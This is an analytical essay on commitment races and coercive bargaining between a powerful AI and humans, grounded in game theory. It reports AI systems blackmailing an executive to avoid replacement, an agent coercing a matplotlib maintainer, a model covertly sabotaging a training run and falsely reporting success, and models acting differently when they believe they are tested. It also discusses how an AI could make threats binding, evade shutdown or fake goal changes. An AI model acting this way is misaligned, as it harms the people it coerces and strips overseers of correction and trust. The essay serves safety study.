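But this result assumes that the AI can only steal, trade or leave humans alone. If it could also bind itself to punishing people severely for producing too little, they would have a reason to produce, and it could then take the zinc without paying. Threats can therefore be useful to an AI that wants people's effort, even if it is certain to win any war.

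### Goliath's Curse

A dominant AI may also want humans to surrender simply to avoid having to fight them. But threats meant to make another state act often fail, even though states usually direct them at much weaker opponents. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, proposes that weak states resist because giving in would earn them a reputation for giving in and invite more demands. The strong state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but according to Sechser, its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much compensation the weaker side needs.

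His example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a revised border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. At one point his negotiators went over a map with the Finns and asked whether they might give up a particular island. The Finns refused the Soviet terms, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland lost and ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

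In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models how fear of further demands changes a target's behaviour. To apply his model to AI, suppose an AI has a 0.8 chance of winning a war and does not know whether fighting would cost humans 0.15 or 0.05 of the value in dispute. In a single dispute, humans with the higher cost would concede up to 0.95. If they expect a later dispute worth half as much, they will concede only up to 0.90. If the AI demands more than that, they do better to fight, because fighting persuades the AI that their costs are low, and it will demand less next time.

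Sechser's model also supports the earlier point that an AI with lower war costs takes bigger risks. Suppose that, before the dispute, the AI is equally likely to hold any belief about the odds that humans have the lower cost. Its demand then fails about 4 per cent of the time if a war would cost it 0.2, and about 20 per cent of the time if a war would cost it only 0.01. The stronger AI still does better on average, despite failing more often.

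Humans might fully believe a powerful AI's threats and still resist, because they expected surrender to bring further demands. Making the threat more binding would then gain the AI nothing, but a believable promise to make no further demands could let it avoid a war.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation than reputation. A target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it tries to keep what it has for as long as it can. In 2018 they presented 1,028 Americans with an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam. Chinese superiority made China's threats more credible but its assurances less so, and having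 kept the agreement made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the assurances.

The survey measured public opinion about a fictional dispute between states, so it is only indirect evidence of how governments would deal with an AI. It does point to a difficulty for a newly dominant AI. Humans would have seen it show restraint only while they could still punish it, which is little evidence of how it will behave once they no longer can.

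*On Death Ground* (2010), a study of why weak states resist great powers, puts more weight on survival, arguing that weak states resist when a demand threatens their existence. Great powers have often overcome distrust by involving third parties or by asking for concessions step by step. An AI could also make its demands step by step, but it would have more trouble finding a third party, because anyone able to hold a dominant AI to its word would need comparable power.

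Goliath's Curse matters to an AI only as long as it would still lose something by fighting. Stalin was far stronger than Finland, but he lost an army's worth of men in the war. An AI that would lose nothing by fighting could treat a refusal as a minor delay.

### When the AI has rivals

Thompson shows that rival AIs of similar strength could restrain an AI far stronger than humans. If people can move part of their production into a rival's territory, an AI that seizes everything will lose future income, so a patient enough AI takes less, for the same reason as the monopolist that taxes. Mohseni finds that this protection is limited. AIs competing for human partners will bid the human share up to at most 1 − θ, which gives people the full value of what they contribute, but competition cannot make that contribution more valuable. Once the AIs no longer depend on humans, they have no reason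 to bid.

Commitments between the AIs could still matter a lot. A war between near equals could badly damage both, which leaves a wide bargaining range and a large gain for whichever commits first. If they were competing for land or energy that humans also need, humans could lose badly from a threat one AI made to another.

People might also regain some leverage by siding with one of several rival AIs. Their help would matter little against a single dominant AI, but it could decide a close contest between rivals, and an AI that needed it would have reason to offer them binding promises in return.

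It is hard to say how many rivals there would be. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that millions of copies of the first AI with broadly human abilities would act as a single decision-maker, if they had identical goals and could coordinate. The number of copies would then overstate how much competition humans could exploit. Salib and Goldstein also think that the first such AI might discourage investment in others.

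### When the AI wants nothing from humans

Independence might make an AI less dangerous, because it removes one reason to exploit people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and, in the long run, legal rights such as self-ownership and the ability to make contracts. As Mohseni reports the argument, an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If humans care only about what they can consume, satisfying them takes few resources, and an AI with a limited goal gains little by taking what they have.

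Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching human resources. It would have nothing to demand and so no use for a threat. But an AI whose goals could always absorb more resources would want the land, energy and materials that people live on, and it could leave them with less just by outbidding them. Humans may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist that. Once humans have lost all their leverage, they can be as well off as before AI only if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare.

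Thompson considers an AI that has no interest in human resources but harms people as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the AI is self-sufficient, because people would have to offer something it wanted and could not get more easily for itself.

The most useful commitment for an AI that meant to leave humans alone would be a promise to do so. Once it was invulnerable, the AI would have little reason to care whether anyone believed its promise. The promise would be much more useful earlier, while frightened humans could still halt the AI's development.

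## Why a weak AI's commitments are not believed

In the earlier comparison of three AIs, the weak one, which would almost certainly lose an open conflict, had a credibility of 0.05. That figure was an assumption. Whether it is reasonable depends on five conditions that a commitment must meet before humans have good reason to believe it:

- The AI can do what it threatens or promises.
- It cannot undo the commitment.
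- Humans can see that it cannot.
- Humans cannot cancel the commitment by retraining, deleting or shutting down the AI.
- The AI acts as one agent, so that what one copy commits to also binds other copies and later versions.

Credibility drops quickly because all five conditions have to hold at once. If they were independent and each held with a probability of 0.8, credibility would be about 0.33. At 0.55 each, it would be about 0.05, the value used in the earlier comparison. The conditions are not really independent. For example, the access that lets humans inspect an AI usually lets them change it too.

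### Having something to threaten with

Even a weak AI may be able to do the kinds of harm that take only an email. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests in which 16 models from several developers acted as an email agent at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. The prompts suggested that milder methods would fail, because colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and the board could not be reached.

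The researchers ran each model 100 times. In the main version, they told the model to serve American interests, and its replacement had the opposite goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, GPT-4o in 15 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the replacement had the same goals as the model, Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86 per cent of runs, but GPT-4.1 did so in none. No model attempted blackmail in a control version with no planned replacement and no conflict of goals.

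These models could find leverage and use it to make a threat. One message to the executive included the necessary promise: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." But the tests counted attempts, and no real person had to decide whether to believe the threats. The models also didn't bind themselves to anything. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 only hinted at the affair, reasoning that this would preserve plausible deniability. A threat that the sender can later deny does not commit the sender to carrying it out. In other runs, models told Kyle's wife or the whole staff about the affair straight away, so they had nothing left to threaten him with.

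Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, so the percentages don't estimate how often models would do this at work. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team as saying the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers".

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since reported a real case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. An autonomous agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision. Because the attack came after the refusal, it was a punishment that the maintainer couldn't have weighed when he made his decision.

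A weak AI usually lacks the ability to do enough harm to make humans give up something important. It could gain that ability through wider access, for instance to payment systems, unpublished research or the controls of a power grid.

### Being unable to back down

A threat is more believable if the threatener would lose something by backing down. Vincent Crawford (1982) built the first formal model of this idea. Two players each demand a share of a prize. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player can either stick to its demand or take a loss to back down and accept what the other has offered. If both stick, neither gets anything. When they make their demands, neither player knows how large its own loss from backing down would be.

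*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model so that the cost of backing down from a commitment is either zero or larger than the whole prize. The commitment holds when the cost is large, which happens with probability q. There is always an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability q², because both turn out to be bound. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Two sides whose commitments each hold only 30 per cent of the time could deadlock in 9 per cent of cases.

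Abhinay Muthoo (1996) assumed instead that both players know the costs in advance and that backing down costs more the further one retreats. A player's share then increases with its own cost of backing down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reaches a similar result with a simpler second stage. Suppose that giving up one unit of its demand costs the AI k_A on top of the unit itself, and costs humans k_H. The AI's share of the prize then lies between

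k_A / (1 + k_A + k_H) and (1 + k_A) / (1 + k_A + k_H).

The prize in this model corresponds to the bargaining range, since a failure to agree leaves both sides with nothing extra.

| AI's cost of backing down (k_A) | Humans' cost of backing down (k_H) | AI's share of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 to 1 |

The AI's chance of winning a war determines where the bargaining range lies, but it doesn't appear in the formula. How the two sides divide the range depends on what they would lose by backing down.

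People often stand to lose something by retreating from a demand, even if they haven't arranged it. A union leader who accepts less than he publicly demanded may lose his job. Dutta describes how the Indian activist Anna Hazare demanded changes to an anti-corruption bill and attracted so much public support that retreating would have ruined his standing. The government had less to lose by retreating, and it backed down. An AI that issues a demand in a chat window has no job, voters or savings to lose, so k_A is close to zero. To make its commitment believable, it would need something valuable that it would lose by retreating, or a mechanism that acted without its further approval.

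These two remedies could have different effects. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) studied devices that have a fixed chance of forcing a player to stick to a demand and otherwise fail. Both players then demand everything, and there is always some risk of deadlock. Dutta finds that the risk can disappear when players stick only if backing down would leave them worse off than sticking. A greedy demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stick, which discourages greed. An AI that rewrote its own code so that it could not back down would be closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

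### What models signalled and what they did

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models handle non-binding threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither saw the other's choice for that turn before making its own.

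Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in half. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. It later exploited that trust at middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, by going further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18 per cent of the time when a player had actually used tactical nuclear weapons. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time despite having more nuclear power than its opponents (57 per cent against 43), because they had learned that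 it would hold back.

The simulations therefore support the view that strength alone doesn't make threats credible. They cannot show how well a binding commitment would have worked, because the rules provided no way to make one. The opponents were also other language models, which may be more stubborn than people, and the two sides were near equals.

### Being seen to be bound

Humans would also need to know that the AI had bound itself, and even a small doubt could matter a great deal. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that the first mover's advantage can vanish if the second mover sees the first move with slight noise. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this idea with a game in which a leader moves before a follower. The table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks. Its labels replace the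 neutral "left" and "right" used in the experiment.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is firm** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is soft** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

As in Conitzer's game, the leader gains by committing to the move that would otherwise give it a lower payoff. When the follower observes perfectly, the leader is firm, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

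Suppose the follower gets the wrong signal one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will be firm, it treats a signal of softness as an error and yields anyway. The leader can then be soft and get 6.40, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. If the follower is certain that the leader will be soft, it treats a signal of firmness as an error and resists, so the leader gains nothing by being firm. A soft leader and a resisting follower are therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. It gives the leader 3.20, the same as if there had been no first move.

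Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding random choices. Huck and Müller's game with 1 per cent noise has another equilibrium, in which the leader is firm 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields after a firm signal and yields about half the time after a soft one. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost the full advantage, and it is still 4.60 with 10 per cent noise. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with more players, at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly always survives approximately when noise is added.

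The experiment supported van Damme and Hurkens. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders were firm in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. But these followers learned after each round what the leader had really done, and could adjust. Humans facing their first serious threat from an AI would have no such practice. If they were sure that weak AIs only bluff, they would dismiss real evidence of a commitment as a glitch, and Bagwell's equilibrium would be the more likely one.

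The evidence would also be noisy, because an AI that has bound itself can send the same message as one that is bluffing or following a prankster's prompt. Testing copies of it beforehand may not help much, because an AI that behaves differently in tests gives observers poor evidence of what it will do outside them. In 500 further runs of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. What it stated may not reflect what it believed.

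### Changing one's own goals

An AI might bind itself to its threats and promises by making itself want to carry them out. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea, which goes back to Steve Omohundro. An AI could add a strong dislike of breaking its word, or a taste for revenge, to its utility function, which is a complete description of how much it values each possible outcome. It would then prefer to carry out a threat even when doing so sets back its other goals.

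In the opening story, a weak AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers are considering whether to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goals to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips with divided goals than if it is switched off.

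Miller and colleagues argue that when others respond to an AI's goals themselves, the AI can do better by changing those goals than by just behaving as if they had changed. For example, good behaviour would not protect it from a villain with a brain scanner who shoots anyone with the wrong values. An AI will therefore usually change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the change. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to change its goals, which agrees with the upper end of the three-part claim.

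In bargaining, an agent's changing itself to find low offers unbearable could be very effective. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one would find any share below $80 unbearable, the other will probably give it $80. If both agents had made this change, they would get nothing.

An AI would have difficulty proving that the change to its goals is real and permanent. It would serve its original goals even better by convincing others that it had changed without actually changing. It might also hide a program that later restored the old goals, even against the wishes of its altered self. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code, rewrite it to be easier to understand, or submit it to a program that reveals its goals and nothing else. None of these is straightforward for today's language models, which have no utility function written in their code.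 Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from them.

The ability to edit goals could also weaken ordinary trust. People often keep their word to protect their reputation. An AI that has cheated could edit its goals again and regain its partners' trust. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, so others should rely less on its reputation.

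Openness can also hurt a weak agent. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows the AI can lie, it can't tell whether the castle is strong, so it only raids the fields. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. An AI that made itself transparent to prove a threat might similarly reveal how little it could do.

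### The off switch

In the game of Chicken, neither driver can remove the other car, but humans may be able to remove a weak AI before it carries out its threat. They would then not have to choose between giving in and suffering the harm.

Developers have already trained the blackmail behaviour out of their models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) takes the 2025 tests as its case study. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has gone through the same evaluation without attempting blackmail. Newer models might still make threats elsewhere, because training on prompts very close to the test can suppress the behaviour without changing what a model does in unfamiliar situations. But the results do show that developers can remove a tendency to make a particular threat within about a year, and an AI whose developers can do that is not bound by its commitments.

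Lynch and colleagues found a model that took this power into account. They put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research project at an AI company, where it had objected to a training run and been overruled. It reasoned that the team would probably restart the run if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly replaced a file to make the run have no effect, and reported success. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Ten of the other eleven models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although many blocked or altered the work and told the team.

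A weak AI may be more likely to resort to sabotage, which works only while humans don't know about it, than to make threats. For a threat to work, the AI has to tell humans about it, which also gives them a reason to switch the AI off.

To protect a commitment from cancellation, an AI would need copies that humans couldn't reach, or a mechanism that carried out the threatened harm if the AI was shut down. It would also be safer if people depended on it too heavily to turn it off. Any of these would give it more power, so it might no longer count as weak.

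### Many copies and later versions

A person who makes a threat is usually the same person the next day, but a deployed language model runs as many separate copies. Unless the copies share a memory, each has access only to its own conversation, so one copy's threat may have no effect on what the others do.

Small changes in circumstances can also alter what a model does. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its rate of blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost them all, but it won 75 per cent of its games with one. Someone who had seen it play only one kind of game would have badly misjudged it in the other. After retraining, a successor may also not share the goals that made its predecessor's threat believable.

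Shared long-term memory or a common record of commitments that every copy consulted would help an AI's copies act together. Copies might also be trained to honour each other's agreements. A weak AI would mostly depend on its developer for these things. Some commitments need less unity than others. A single copy can carry out a commitment to leak a document, but nearly all copies have to keep a promise never to seize power, for as long as they have the opportunity to break it.

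Promises are also harder to believe than threats because humans often can't quickly check whether the AI will keep them. If an AI offers to reveal that its copies have been sabotaging research, humans can check the evidence at once. If it promises to do honest safety research from now on, they may need months or years to find out whether the work contains subtle flaws. If it promises not to seize power, they can never confirm this in advance, because an AI that means to keep the promise behaves just like one that is waiting for a better chance. A threat is easier to demonstrate, since an AI can do a small amount of damage to show that it could do more.

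### When weakness helps

A weak AI's threat can still be credible if the AI expects deletion whatever it does. It loses nothing by carrying out the threat, so it doesn't need to bind itself. Humans would believe it just as they would believe an overwhelmingly stronger AI, because neither has anything to lose by fighting. Payne's games give some support to this. When GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline, it abandoned its restraint and escalated sharply, surprising opponents that expected it to hold back. However, it commanded a nuclear arsenal in these games, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

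If a desperate AI expects to be deleted even after humans comply, it has no reason to keep a promise to hold back in return, so humans have no reason to comply. A reprieve would give the AI something to lose, but only if it believed the reprieve would last, which depends on what humans can credibly promise.

As in Chicken, a doubtful threat can also work if the threatened harm is large compared with the demand. If an AI threatens damage equal to 5% of everything at stake, and there is a 5% chance that it would follow through, humans who refuse would lose 0.25% of the total on average. They would do better to grant a demand for 0.1%, provided that they couldn't remove the AI and didn't expect more demands.

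An experiment with people shows that a disadvantaged bargainer can benefit from being able to bind itself. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders in an ultimatum game commit beforehand to rejecting some offers. When only the responder can commit, it faces the same incentives as the proposer in the ordinary game and could in theory demand nearly everything. Responders used this power to their advantage, but they demanded less than proposers usually do. In late rounds, almost no money was lost to rejected offers, whereas the ordinary game still had significant losses.

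Chlass and Miettinen found that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity could explain this moderation. An AI might have neither motive, and might demand much more. The experiment also gave responders commitments that were credible from the start, whereas a weak AI would have to make its own commitments credible.

The best argument against the claim that a weak AI's commitments are not believed is that AI systems could one day be easier to verify than people. Nobody can inspect a person's mind to check that a threat is sincere, but an AI's weights are a complete record that others can copy, examine and run as often as they like. If researchers learned to read goals from weights, an AI might be able to prove its commitment in a way that no human could.

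For now, however, developers who can read a model's weights can usually also change them. They might verify that the AI was committed to a threat and then train the commitment away. Publishing the weights would partly separate these two abilities, since anyone could inspect the weights and nobody could recall every copy. But anyone could also modify their own copy, so humans would still need to know which version they were dealing with and whether they could shut it down.

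## How a commitment race between AI and humans would run in the middle range

In the middle range, both sides could gain by binding themselves first, because each can do enough damage for the other to take its threats seriously. Suppose an AI runs a large share of the world's data centres and disagrees with a group of governments about how much of the computing power it may use for its own purposes. As in the middle case of the earlier comparison, each side would get 0.3 of everything at stake from a conflict and 0.5 from an even division.

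### From preparation to bargaining

DiGiovanni models how a dispute like this could unfold between two AIs. Before they bargain, each can prepare, commit itself partly or fully, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments.

Preparing includes thinking through strategies and developing better ways to make or prove a commitment. The AI in the example might study how each government has responded to past ultimatums, and the governments might pay for better tools to inspect the AI.

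An agent can make a partial commitment first and settle the details once it has learned more. It might rule out ever accepting less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor whose decision-making the other side can check.

Each agent eventually commits to a single program, a rule for what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to the other agent's program. One of DiGiovanni's examples demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides disagree, so an agent with this program doesn't simply give way to whoever commits first.

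T is the first moment at which both agents know which program the other has chosen. Bargaining starts at T and may be brief. The agents tell each other their demands and what they will do if they can't agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback plan, which could be to leave the resource alone or start a conflict.

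DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, and leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers. None of these simplifications fits a dispute between an AI and humans.

Humans have no program that an AI could read. Their nearest equivalents are laws, treaties and standing orders, which a later government can repeal or a frightened one can ignore. The AI may therefore never learn what humans are committed to, and T may never arrive. Each side would then have to bargain without knowing whether the other was bound.

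The AI could also keep its preparations hidden, while governments would have to do much of theirs in public, where the AI could follow them. But humans might be able to retrain the AI or cut its computing power while it was still preparing, which could be a better use of their time before T than making any commitment.

### When both sides commit

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, both sides try to bind themselves to claiming the whole bargaining range. Each attempt costs little and succeeds with probability q. As in Crawford's model, the sides end up in conflict if both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q².

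The table applies this result to the middle case, where a conflict destroys 0.4 of everything at stake. It assumes the sides divide the range evenly if both attempts fail.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Chance of conflict (q²) | Expected loss to both sides together | Expected share of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
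| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.324 | 0.34 |

Better commitment technology makes both sides worse off in the middle range. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected loss grows from under 0.04 to about 0.2.

Neither side can escape this by holding back on its own. If the other side's attempt to commit fails, a side that has committed gets the whole range instead of half. If the other side's attempt succeeds, a side that has committed ends up in a conflict worth 0.3 to it, the same as it would have got by conceding the whole range. Apart from the small loss from making the attempt, trying to commit can therefore only help. With q at 0.7, trying adds about 0.04 to a side's expected share even if the other side is certain to try as well. Both sides therefore try, and each can expect 0.40 instead of the 0.50 it would have had if neither had tried.

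This reasoning doesn't hold if commitments never fail. A side gains nothing by trying to commit when its opponent is certain to be bound, so even a slight disadvantage to trying is reason enough not to. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes in this case: one side gets the whole range, the other side gets it, or there is a high probability of conflict.

The AI and humans would probably not be equally good at binding themselves. Suppose the AI's attempts succeed 70 per cent of the time and humans' attempts 20 per cent. If both try, there is a conflict 14 per cent of the time, and the AI can expect 0.57 and humans 0.37. If humans don't try, they can expect 0.36 and there is no conflict. Humans would therefore be running a 14 per cent risk of a catastrophic conflict to gain about 0.01. In the model, this is a good bet, but most people probably wouldn't see it that way.

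Conflict is much less likely if the sides can back down. In Dutta's 2012 model, the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) extends that model to many rounds, with both sides making new demands in the next round if neither backs down. In equilibrium they always eventually agree on a division that wastes nothing, so the only loss comes from delay.

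Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI demands 60 and humans demand 50. If humans backed down, they would get 40 and lose a further amount for the 10 they gave up. If that further loss were also 10, they would be left with 30. If they expected to get 50 in the next round and waiting reduced the value of that 50 by a tenth, holding out would be worth 45 to them and they would stick to their demand. If waiting halved its value, holding out would be worth only 25 and they would back down.

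In Dutta's model, high costs of backing down don't lead to war. What Dutta calls familiar bargainers, who never follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate, agree immediately. As the costs become very high, only one division remains possible, which depends on each side's patience and how the two sides' costs compare. In other equilibria, the sides make extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement. An AI and a group of governments in their first serious dispute would hardly be familiar bargainers, so some delay seems likely.

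If the AI had made itself unable to retreat but a government could still retreat with some political damage, humans would usually back down. Conflict would then be less likely than in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, but the AI would get better terms.

Experiments suggest that people may make incompatible commitments less often than theory predicts. Chlass and Miettinen also ran a version of their game in which two players dividing 12 euros committed at the same time and could not back down. If their commitments were incompatible, one player got 2 euros and the other got nothing. Both usually committed to about half, and in late rounds they wasted almost none of the money. An even split was an obvious choice, and they had several rounds to learn it. An AI and humans might have no equally obvious split, and might not get a second round.

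### What faster thinking buys

An AI that thinks much faster than people can choose its commitment earlier. Suppose it needs an hour for a decision that would take a human team a week, and that humans then need three weeks to verify that it is bound. Humans would know of the commitment after about 21 days instead of 28. Even faster thinking could save at most another hour. Until humans know, the commitment gives the AI no leverage over them, and they may bind themselves to an incompatible position.

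Delays in verifying commitments endanger both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. Similarly, if an AI decided within an hour but took weeks to prove its commitment, humans would have plenty of time to lock in an incompatible demand of their own.

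Speed is probably more useful for preparation. In a week, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people could spend the equivalent of nearly two years working out what each government would concede. By the earlier calculations, good information about humans can be worth nearly as much to the AI as the ability to bind itself. The AI could also use the time to prepare evidence that humans could check quickly, which would shorten the three weeks.

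Fast reactions can also make a commitment more effective once it is in place. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose pricing algorithm reacts faster than its rival and follows a fixed rule over many periods. The firm chooses the rule so that high prices are in the rival's own interest. The firm can then earn more than it would under full collusion, even when the rival cares only about immediate profits. In simulations, a rival that learned how to set its prices soon settled on those that suited the firm with the algorithm.

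A rival like this learns the rule from the consequences of its own prices, so nobody has to explain it. Similarly, an AI could respond to every new restriction with a short outage in its data centres, and officials would soon learn what to avoid. But this requires many small encounters. In a single showdown over whether to shut the AI down, humans couldn't learn its rule by trial and error.

### Refusing to listen

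A slower side can protect itself by staying out of reach of the other side's threats. Schelling points out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He even suggests a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, since a kidnapper who couldn't reach them couldn't expect a ransom.

DiGiovanni applies this idea to an agent that wants to commit to a sophisticated program but can't yet do so credibly. In the meantime, its opponent might commit to a high demand, but would want to only if that could influence the agent. By closing its information channel until it can commit credibly, the agent can show that the opponent's commitment won't influence it. This could suit governments, which might need months to agree on a position.

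Before making its commitment, the AI would have to know that the channel was closed. As Schelling notes, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already committed to the threat. If both sides close their channels, neither can deter the other, and each may commit itself to a demand that the other won't accept. DiGiovanni also warns of this risk.

However, DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that an agent that waits to see the other's program invites a higher demand. Looking first signals that it intends to adapt, so the other agent has an incentive to write a program that demands more from anyone who looks.

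In the middle case, suppose the AI would leave humans 0.4 if they looked at its demand before making their own. If they instead committed to demanding 0.5 without looking, they would get 0.5 if the AI's demand was compatible and 0.3 from a conflict if it wasn't. They should look unless they think the chance of a compatible demand is greater than one half. If each side was confident that the other's demand would be compatible, they could easily end up in a conflict.

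Humans would find it hard not to listen. An AI could publish its threat, send it to thousands of officials, or convey it by causing a blackout. Humans would also lose an important safeguard if they stopped monitoring the AI. They might do better to keep listening but give the people who receive the AI's messages no authority to make concessions. Schelling gives the example of trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars. The other side can't pressure them with a threat about another tariff, because they have no power to respond to it.

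### Would rational agents race at all?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a commitment race can happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. On his view, a sound decision theory (a theory of how agents should choose) would not reward an agent for committing first. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and one commits to demanding $6. If the other considers $5 fair, it should accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the first player would have done better to ask for $5, no matter how early it committed.

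In the middle case, humans' policy would be to accept an AI's demand for 0.6 slightly less than two thirds of the time and otherwise fight. The AI would then expect slightly less from making the demand than the 0.5 it would get from an even division. If it made the demand anyway, humans would expect about 0.37, compared with 0.4 if they always gave in. The policy is therefore better for humans than always giving in if it deters more than about a quarter of such demands.

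For this policy to work, humans would have to convince the AI that there was a one-in-three chance they would start a catastrophic war over a tenth of what was at stake. The two sides would also need similar ideas of what was fair. If the AI honestly thought its fair share was 0.6 and followed the same policy, it would sometimes fight when humans demanded half.

People seem to have a rough version of this policy already. Chlass and Miettinen note that responders in ultimatum games are very likely to reject offers of 20 per cent or less. But rejecting an offer in those games costs only a few euros.

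Kokotajlo replies that his argument was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, who look only at the future consequences of each action. He agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will. Developers might build in a textbook decision theory, or an AI might pick up narrow consequentialism early in its development because it works well in many settings. By the time the AI could change how it makes decisions, it might already be caught in a race. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic overall, and suggests, for instance, that an AI could avoid thinking in detail about its opponents' likely commitments until it had found a good way to bargain.

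Yudkowsky's policy also works only if the other side takes it into account. It can't deter an AI that has already bound itself without considering how humans would respond. An AI might even bind itself early for this reason, hoping humans would give in once they saw it could no longer change course.

*Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why greater intelligence might not solve the problem. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Agents need accurate beliefs about each other to reach one, but DiGiovanni argues that AIs might avoid learning enough before they commit, because the knowledge could leave them with a worse deal. Past behaviour would be a poor guide, since earlier disputes would probably have had lower stakes. Even two AIs with the same decision theory might model the dispute differently or pay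 attention to different evidence. An AI and a human government would have even less reason to assume they think alike.

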